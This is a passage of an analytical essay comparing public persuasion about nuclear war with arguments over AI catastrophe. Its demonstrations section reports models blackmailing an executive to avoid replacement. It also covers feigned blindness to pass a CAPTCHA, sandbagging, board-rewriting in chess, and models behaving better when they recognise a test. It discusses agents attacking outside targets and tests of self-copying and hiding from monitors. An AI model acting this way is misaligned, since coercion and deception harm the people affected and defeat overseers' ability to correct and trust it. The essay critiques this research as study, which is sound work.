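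The tests also harmed people. The navy moved 167 islanders off Bikini, giving them the impression that they could soon return, but later tests made the atoll virtually uninhabitable. One of these, the 1954 test that went wrong and dropped fallout on the Lucky Dragon, moved the public more than any other explosion at Bikini.

### Nuclear winter and The Day After

A full nuclear war is too large to demonstrate, so scientists have had to calculate its effects. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a paper in *Science* on what they called nuclear winter. They started with a list of targets and estimated how much smoke and dust the explosions and fires would put into the air, then calculated how much sunlight would still reach the ground and how far temperatures would fall. In their model, a 5,000-megaton war cooled the interiors of continents to between −15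 and −25 °C within weeks. Attacks on cities with only 100 megatons could have a similar effect, because burning cities produce so much smoke.

Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show how winds and ocean warmth would change the result. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that three-dimensional models gave a much milder cooling, and critics of the original paper took this as proof that it had been alarmist. Since 2007 other researchers, using modern climate models, have again projected severe cooling and famine. They and their critics still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay aloft. Only observations from a war or an enormous fire could settle this, so people who are not climate scientists have to decide whose model to trust.

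Models of nuclear winter seem to have influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said in 2000 that the work of Soviet and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. Soviet researchers had run their own calculations and reached similar conclusions, so he did not have to rely on American ones. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons, and he was describing his motives long afterwards, but his account suggests that a simulation can help create common knowledge between rivals when each side can repeat it.

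The television film *The Day After* made nuclear war easier to picture than temperature curves could, by following ordinary families in and around Kansas City before and after an attack. About 100 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would win people over to their cause, and some conservatives feared it would.

The political scientist William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the 1983 broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film that shows a nuclear attack on Kansas City. *Before and After The Day After* (1986) reported almost no change in opinions about defence, arms control or the likelihood of war. One explanation is that viewers already thought a nuclear war would be horrible and already disagreed about how to prevent it, so supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence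 could both feel that the film confirmed their views.

President Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, and admirers of the film sometimes give it part of the credit. But Reagan had said for years that he wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and the diary entry is weak evidence that the film led to the treaty. The entry does suggest that who sees a film may matter more than how many people see it, and polls of average opinion would miss an effect on one president.

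### Demonstrations of AI misbehaviour

Viewers in 1983 knew that nuclear weapons worked, but many people doubt that AI systems would ever do what the warnings describe. Researchers have therefore tried to demonstrate that behavior on a small scale.

The best-known attempt is *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers placed 16 models from several companies in simulated office jobs, with a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model or had adopted goals that conflicted with the model's, and they contained damaging information about the executive responsible. In the version that became famous, the researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail him to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs,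 GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Instructing the models not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

Newspapers eagerly covered the story, although the blackmail scenario was invented and Anthropic reported that it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

A few weeks later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They wrote that they wanted better evidence because they took the risks seriously. They compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee,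 Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and Nim may have learned only that moving his hands would get him an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the AI studies. A famous story has GPT-4 hiring a worker online and pretending to be blind so that he would solve a test designed to keep out machines. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers, which they did. That result is also what one would expect if models simply follow instructions. The authors of a chess study counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, though a model may just have played badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main claim about one model, o3, which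 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.)

They object that the blackmail experiment's designers closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary office. They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the frightening story. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver between the two. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, although the conflict between instructions has the same structure as in many studies of resistance to shutdown. Finally, they compare models to actors, who can play gangsters convincingly without revealing any wish to hurt people.

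Defenders of these experiments can reasonably reply that engineers crash cars into walls at chosen speeds without claiming that drivers usually do so. An earlier study, in which a model traded on inside information, was presented only as an "existence proof". Anthropic's study also included a comparison that the critics ask for. When the emails contained neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement, the models almost never resorted to blackmail, so something in the situation was causing it. The comparison with actors is less comforting when the model has access to a company's email, because blackmail harms the recipient whether or not there was any sincere intent behind it.

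It is still unclear how the models would behave outside the test. In one version, Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by whether the model, in its written reasoning, treated the situation as real or as a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the "real" runs and 6.5 per cent of the "test" runs. This may mean that tests make models look safer than they are, but the researchers did not control which runs fell into each group, and the groups may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

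Later work came closer to a proper experiment. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules had cut the rate of such behaviour in o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. Misbehaviour fell when the researchers altered the model's reasoning to make that recognition more likely, and rose when they made it less likely, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from spotting the tests. In 2026 the UK institute compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model and likewise reported how often each attacked targets outside its task, which is more informative than a single striking transcript.

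The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counters one part of the criticism, since nobody had written a story inviting the AI agents to attack an outside company. It does not validate the blackmail figures, because an experiment can be bad even when the danger it points to is real.

### Whether such evidence changes minds

Summerfield and colleagues worry that phrases such as "the model understands" and "the model is willing" lead readers to see intentions where there may be none. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording affects readers' views. They surveyed Americans on topics such as losing control of AI and the value of safety testing, before and after giving them seven or eight pages to read. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the systems that recommend films and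 products, with or without human-like wording. A fifth group read three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After exclusions, 815 people remained, 97 of them in the fifth group.

The wording made little or no difference. The articles about catastrophe shifted readers' views substantially, and those readers described AI in more human terms afterwards. Opinions about AI were therefore easier to change than opinions about nuclear policy had been in 1983, perhaps because fewer people had settled views on AI.

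The finding about wording is some comfort to researchers accused of exaggerating, but the neutral texts contained no claim that a model was plotting, and a scientist can still draw a bad inference from a misleading word. Participants answered the second survey straight after reading, so nobody knows whether the larger effect lasted. They also read arguments and warnings rather than the results of a controlled demonstration, and they were paid members of an online panel, while demonstrations of AI misbehaviour are often aimed at officials. If Eberhart's interviews are any guide, many readers could come to agree that AI is dangerous but leave it to the government to worry about.

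### Why a safe demonstration looks contrived

To show safely that an AI system could escape human control, researchers might build a fictional company on computers with no outside connection and give the system fictional secrets to find. Sceptics can object that the system was completing a story, or that real barriers would have stopped it. The researchers can respond by using real software, removing the hints and giving the system more freedom. Each change makes the result harder to dismiss, but it also makes a real escape easier, and a completely convincing demonstration would be an actual loss of control.

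The OpenAI test that ended in the Hugging Face intrusion moved partly in this direction by accident. Its result was harder to dismiss than the blackmail experiment's, but only because the test was no longer a simulation.

More capable models make the problem worse. If they can tell a fake company from a real one, good behaviour in the fake one is weaker evidence, and testers need more realistic tests to learn anything. Demonstrations also carry a risk that Franck and his colleagues identified in 1945. Officials who see that an AI system can break into a well-defended network may decide that nobody should have it, or that their own country must have it first.

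Researchers can escape part of the dilemma by demonstrating the steps of a catastrophe separately. One test might show that a model can copy itself to another computer, and another that it can hide what it is doing from its monitors. Each test would run behind barriers that would hold even if the model had both abilities. Sceptics could help design the tests and say in advance which result would change their minds, so that they could not easily dismiss the outcome as contrived. This would have answered much of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism. The tests could not show that the steps would occur together in the world, or that people would fail to recover if they did. Those claims would still rest on judgement, as do the equivalent claims about smoke from burning cities.

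### Who could speak in place of survivors

Demonstrations may provide proof, but not a speaker who has moral authority. People who work in AI laboratories are the obvious candidates for that role, and the Chicago scientists of 1945 were an early example of such insiders. They described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They wrote this before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, so they had not witnessed the harm, but they knew what the project had built and could explain why other countries would soon build it too.

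That authority had little effect at the time. James Franck took the memorandum to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war was out of town, and the secretary may never have read it. A later petition by Szilard gathered 67 signatures at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee and 69 in Chicago, but it did not reach the president before the bombing of Hiroshima. The memorandum became public only in May 1946, with parts cut by censors. By then the scientists had an audience, because the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that they understood the weapon's power.

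AI staff have a similar kind of knowledge and some of the same difficulties in sharing it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies know much more about the risks of their systems than the public does, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from informing the public. Laboratory staff have since signed other letters, including *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Outsiders can learn from such letters that informed people are worried, but usually not what those people saw, which testimony would have to include.

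Resignations can be more specific. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He had witnessed how the company divided its attention and computing power, but his view on whether AI will escape control was an expert's forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, was prepared to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can be wrong about the future. Those who resign in protest are also a selected group, because colleagues who think the danger is small have no reason to protest publicly.

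People whom AI has already harmed can describe what happened to them. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell died the year before, after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Both parents testified before a US Senate committee in September 2025. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In October, California adopted a law Garcia had supported, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The harm was physical, the victims were young, and the alleged chain of events from a company's product to a death was short enough for legislators to follow.

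Raine and Garcia can speak with great authority about what a product did in their homes and how its maker responded. Their experience gives people a reason to doubt that AI companies will catch serious problems before releasing a system, but it does not show whether a future system could overpower its developers. Treating their sons' deaths as evidence for that would misuse their testimony, and might also weaken it by tying a claim that is largely a matter of record to one that many people reject.

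Hibakusha who spoke about AI would have a different sort of authority. They are among the few living people who can describe from experience what it was like to suffer the effects of a new technology after a few officials decided in secret to use it, ignoring objections from some of the scientists who understood it best. But they haven't seen an AI catastrophe, and they would know no more about AI than their listeners.

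## Persuasion by argument alone

When there are no survivors to testify, and near misses and demonstrations leave others unconvinced, people can still argue that advanced AI might end humanity. For that argument to lead to restraint, a society must be justified in making large sacrifices because of an argument about something nobody has seen, and enough people must find it convincing. Meeting one condition doesn't ensure the other, since people may ignore a good argument or pass a foolish law because a bad one frightened them.

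### Learning to fear what has not happened

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for acting on imagined disasters in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that the effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict, so people will always know less than they need to. His remedy was a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine what might go wrong, let it frighten them, and learn from the fear what they most want to protect. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that Jonas thought ordinary fear would do the most to prevent nuclear war, because people can easily picture their own violent deaths. The fate of people not yet born arouses no such fear, so he thought the living had a duty to cultivate it.

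Jonas concluded that predictions of doom should take priority over predictions of bliss, because nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts this with the precautionary principle, a legal rule that lets governments act against a serious environmental risk before scientists have proved it. Governments following this rule weigh the cost and expect to adjust their measures as evidence comes in. Jonas thought that some uncertainty would never go away and that the mere possibility of the worst case was enough reason to act.

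The main objection is political. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify action, citizens who judge the danger differently have little to argue about. Jonas wondered whether only a well-meaning tyranny, perhaps helped by what Plato called a noble lie, could impose the necessary sacrifices. Dinneen replies that Jonas also wrote these passages to frighten readers, so that they would change while they still had a choice. That may be right, but readers who learn that a philosopher raised one danger for effect have reason to wonder whether he did the same with others.

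Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas from their student days, cared more about how to make people listen. Dupuy quotes Anders's version of the story of Noah in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in, Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. Nobody will be left to mourn them after the flood, so he is mourning them today. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

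Noah acts out in advance the grief of a survivor who will not exist. But a man who was wrong about the flood could wear the same mourning clothes and weep just as convincingly. Noah's performance gets people's attention but gives them no evidence. Even in the parable, a roofer joins the work on the ark only later, when it is raining over the mountains.

People who heed a warning may ridicule it afterwards because nothing happened. Jonas thought this would be deeply unjust to those who gave it, and wrote, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." If a ban on dangerous AI worked, its supporters could point only to the absence of a catastrophe, which their opponents would have predicted anyway.

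The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who draws on both men, thinks that people often fail to act because they do not believe what they know. Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy blames the usual picture of the future as a branching path, in which the disaster never seems quite real because some branches avoid it. He proposes that people treat the catastrophe as already fixed and look back on the present from a time after it, which should make the danger credible enough for them to act.

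This seems to contradict itself, because if people prevent the catastrophe, it was never fixed. Dupuy's answer is to have people picture a catastrophe that they will prevent "barring an accident". Prevention then fails with some probability ε, and he argues that it works only because ε is greater than zero. A catastrophe with no chance of happening would have no place in the future and would no longer frighten anyone.

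A permanent small chance of failure is hard to accept when failure means extinction. A 1 per cent chance per decade adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) raises the more practical objection that Dupuy's plan requires agreement with powerful people who profit from the present course, and that their control over the future may discourage everyone else. Belief in fate could also backfire with AI, since a company that considers superintelligence inevitable has an excuse to build it first.

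Dupuy doesn't require his theory of time to be true, only consistent and useful. A government that wants people to give up something valuable needs reasons that are true as well as useful.

### Restraint without an observed harm

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, examines three ways of estimating the probability of extinction from AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for car crashes, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

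A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve this problem. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance loses 0.0001 points, while one who gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance loses practically nothing. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold and still have a nearly perfect score.

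Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a government should not justify restricting people's freedom with beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert group convened by California's governor put more trust in foresight, arguing that policymakers can rely on modelling, experiments and historical experience as well as on harm that has already occurred. The group pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

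The nuclear example helps the group less than it seems to, because physicists could base that prediction on a tested theory of fission, and Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no comparable theory for AI. The scientists who predicted a nuclear arms race in June 1945 are a better example. They had no theory that could produce a probability, only an argument about what other governments would do. Their prediction was right, although other arguments of that kind have been wrong.

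The two sides disagree more about evidence than about policy. The California group recommended that developers publish safety information, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test their models. A government could defend these measures without believing that AI might cause extinction. A ban on the most capable systems would mean giving up far more and would need a stronger justification.

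The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks governments should consider the size of the possible harm when handling such uncertainty. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put the real figure near 1 in 100. In 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had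 warned against launching in the cold. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone.

So dismissing the danger requires much more certainty than investigating it does. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but that doesn't have to mean banning its source. Engineers who hear of a possible fault should examine it at once, and may still decide to launch. If Price's figure of 1 in 10 million became a legal standard, it would block any system that someone could plausibly call dangerous, because nobody can currently show whether a new AI system's risk is above or below that figure.

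*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists still disagree about the danger, the precautionary principle in international law could in theory require governments to regulate AI. Opponents of regulation cite the same disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

### An argument that could ban anything

Suppose someone claims that a new technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which might justify an expensive ban. Critics cannot cite the lack of past disasters, because nobody would have survived one to report it. The same argument would work against a particle collider or a radio message to distant stars. It would also work in favour of AI, since there may be a one-in-a-million chance that only advanced AI could stop a future plague from killing everyone.

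The legal scholar Cass Sunstein identified this problem before AI was at the centre of such debates. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he called strong versions of the principle "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he still defended a narrower rule for catastrophes, partly because people can underestimate the importance of enormous losses and politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

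When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, some people propose maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible case of such uncertainty, warns that maximin can go badly wrong if eliminating the worst case imposes high risks and costs, gives up very large benefits, or creates new dangers of unknown probability.

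A ban on advanced AI might do all three. Bostrom told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through superintelligence. The magazine also describes a 2024 proposal for worldwide controls on the computing power used to train AI, whose authors warned that such controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

Maximin may not even favour a ban, depending on what counts as the worst case. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out that on Bostrom's original definition, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by living fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. A permanent ban on advanced AI might then be an existential catastrophe too. Most people would probably find that odd. Cremer and Kemp object to letting a small, unrepresentative group decide for everyone which futures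 count as disasters. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against extinction will do more harm than good.

A few tests can keep the argument from justifying everything. The table applies them to bans on particle colliders and on AI more capable than any human.

| Test | Particle colliders | AI more capable than any human |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence for the steps leading to disaster? | No | For some steps, such as agents escaping test environments, but not for a permanent loss of control |
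| Could any observation count against the fear? | Yes: cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and the Earth is still here | Only in part, because people disagree about what safe behaviour by weaker systems shows |
| What dangers would the ban create? | Very few | Lost medical and economic benefits, and possibly intrusive surveillance |
| Could the ban cover only the dangerous activity? | Yes | With difficulty, because capability grows gradually |
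| Could people lift the ban if it proved unnecessary? | Yes | Yes, if the law had an expiry date and people could challenge it |

New Humanist stresses the last of these tests because laws outlast panics. It criticises the European Union's AI Act for having no firm expiry date, although the Act requires periodic reviews.

The case for restraining AI is stronger than the case against colliders, mainly because evidence supports some of its steps. But restraining AI would mean giving up much more than not making mirror bacteria, which scientists have discouraged before anyone has made them. The tests favour a temporary limit on the most capable systems over a permanent ban on a wide range of AI research. The limit would do less damage if the fear proved mistaken, and legislators could extend it if the evidence became stronger.

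### Whether the warning serves the industry

Some critics distrust the argument because of the people who make it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about harm that might come later, which makes existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

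Executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but Kayser-Bril notes that none of them kept to it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

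This sequence suggests, but does not show, that the warning caused the weaker law. The journal *Nature* made a similar accusation in 2023, writing that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies. Price replies that people who do not want to hear a warning often attack the motives of whoever gives it, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. The companies have not always welcomed laws based on the warning. According to New Humanist, lobbying by OpenAI and others helped defeat a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. But a company could still use talk of extinction to impress investors while opposing laws meant to prevent it.

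*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out another argument for giving less attention to extinction, one that does not depend on anyone's motives. The argument is that AI could threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the risk. Societies already have other reasons to do that, the argument goes, and therefore have little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. The last step is the most doubtful, because companies could become more careful and honest and still not know how to control a system more capable than its makers.

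### When experts argue with experts

The best evidence on whether the argument persuades informed people comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the dangers facing humanity by 2100. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer events, and the other 80 were mostly experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, read one another's reasoning, and could earn money for persuading others.

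The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds over the four months, even among the most active participants.

The institute then tried a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

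The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between the two groups, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point. The groups were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent, when the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and how complete the damage could be.

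Both sides in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. When the institute checked the early results that year, it found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and how much they worried about extinction. A sceptic who had badly underestimated AI could still argue that AI reaching this standard was a long way from AI causing human extinction.

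Surveys of AI researchers also suggest that better AI does not by itself make experts more fearful. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade informed opponents by argument. But the institute chose participants for the smaller study because they disagreed strongly, and people who have thought about a question for years may be harder to persuade than people hearing the argument for the first time.

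### What shifts public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harm. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

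The result weakens the charge that the warning distracts the public from other subjects. But legislators' time is more limited than voters' capacity for worry, so the warning might still push other subjects off a legislature's agenda. The experiments did not test this, and they measured only reactions to a few headlines on a screen. Longer articles about catastrophe had a substantial effect in the 2026 experiment by Hou and colleagues, but those participants also answered immediately after reading.

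Public opinion has also shifted outside experiments. New Humanist cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. In 2024, 39 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. The British increase coincided with ChatGPT's rise in popularity and with public warnings signed by well-known scientists, so it is unclear how much argument contributed.

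Many people also say they would support limits on AI development. In a poll of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The question did not cover what they would give up for this.

So far few people have acted on such opinions. New Humanist contrasts the large movements against nuclear weapons and climate change with the handful of small protests about AI. It suggests that AI's promised benefits hold people back, because few want to destroy a machine that might cure a relative's cancer. Dupuy describes another obstacle, citing an English researcher who concluded from many examples that communities tend to recognise a danger only to the extent that they think they can do something about it. If that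 is right, adding a believable plan to a warning of extinction should persuade more people than making the warning more frightening.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

People may also be privately convinced but do nothing because nobody else is acting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades, made this point in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

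He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. If people in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, 98 per cent of groups would have reported the smoke, but only 38 per cent did. When a student was with two actors who ignored the smoke, the rate fell to 10 per cent. Each person tried to appear calm while checking the others for signs of alarm, and so saw only calm people.

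A fire alarm adds little to the warning people get from smoke, but it lets them leave a building without embarrassment because they all know that the others have heard it too. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such signal for artificial general intelligence. Even leading experts can be wrong about how close they are to a breakthrough. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction at only 10 per cent, and three years later he was running the first reactor. Yudkowsky expected many researchers to keep saying that general AI was distant until it was very near, and everyone else to take their calm as a reason to wait.

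Katja Grace, who has run surveys of AI researchers, objected in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups often respond to a danger as evidence builds, without waiting for a single signal that it is acceptable to act. The polls support her in part, since concern has grown gradually. But that concern has led to little action, and Yudkowsky was trying to explain the inaction.

Expert statements have partly served as an alarm. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Price observes that by that autumn people were discussing the subject in the White House and Downing Street. A politician could now raise it without seeming eccentric. But some of the most prominent signatories went on building more capable systems, like people in Latané and Darley's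 room who shout "fire" and then carry on with their forms. The statement also did not ask anyone to do anything in particular.

Thresholds agreed in advance could be more useful. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. People leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even if they doubt there is a fire, because they agreed to do so beforehand. Similarly, the sceptics in the 2023 study could agree in advance to a pause if independent evaluators found that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, even though the finding would barely change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

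The Seoul promises lack much of what makes a fire alarm work. Each company chooses its own threshold, can revise it, and largely decides whether its own model has crossed it. An alarm for AI would need a test run by outsiders, a result that rivals learn at the same time, and a response that everyone knows in advance. False alarms would also be a problem, because after a few costly pauses in which nothing happened, companies and governments would probably ignore the next one.
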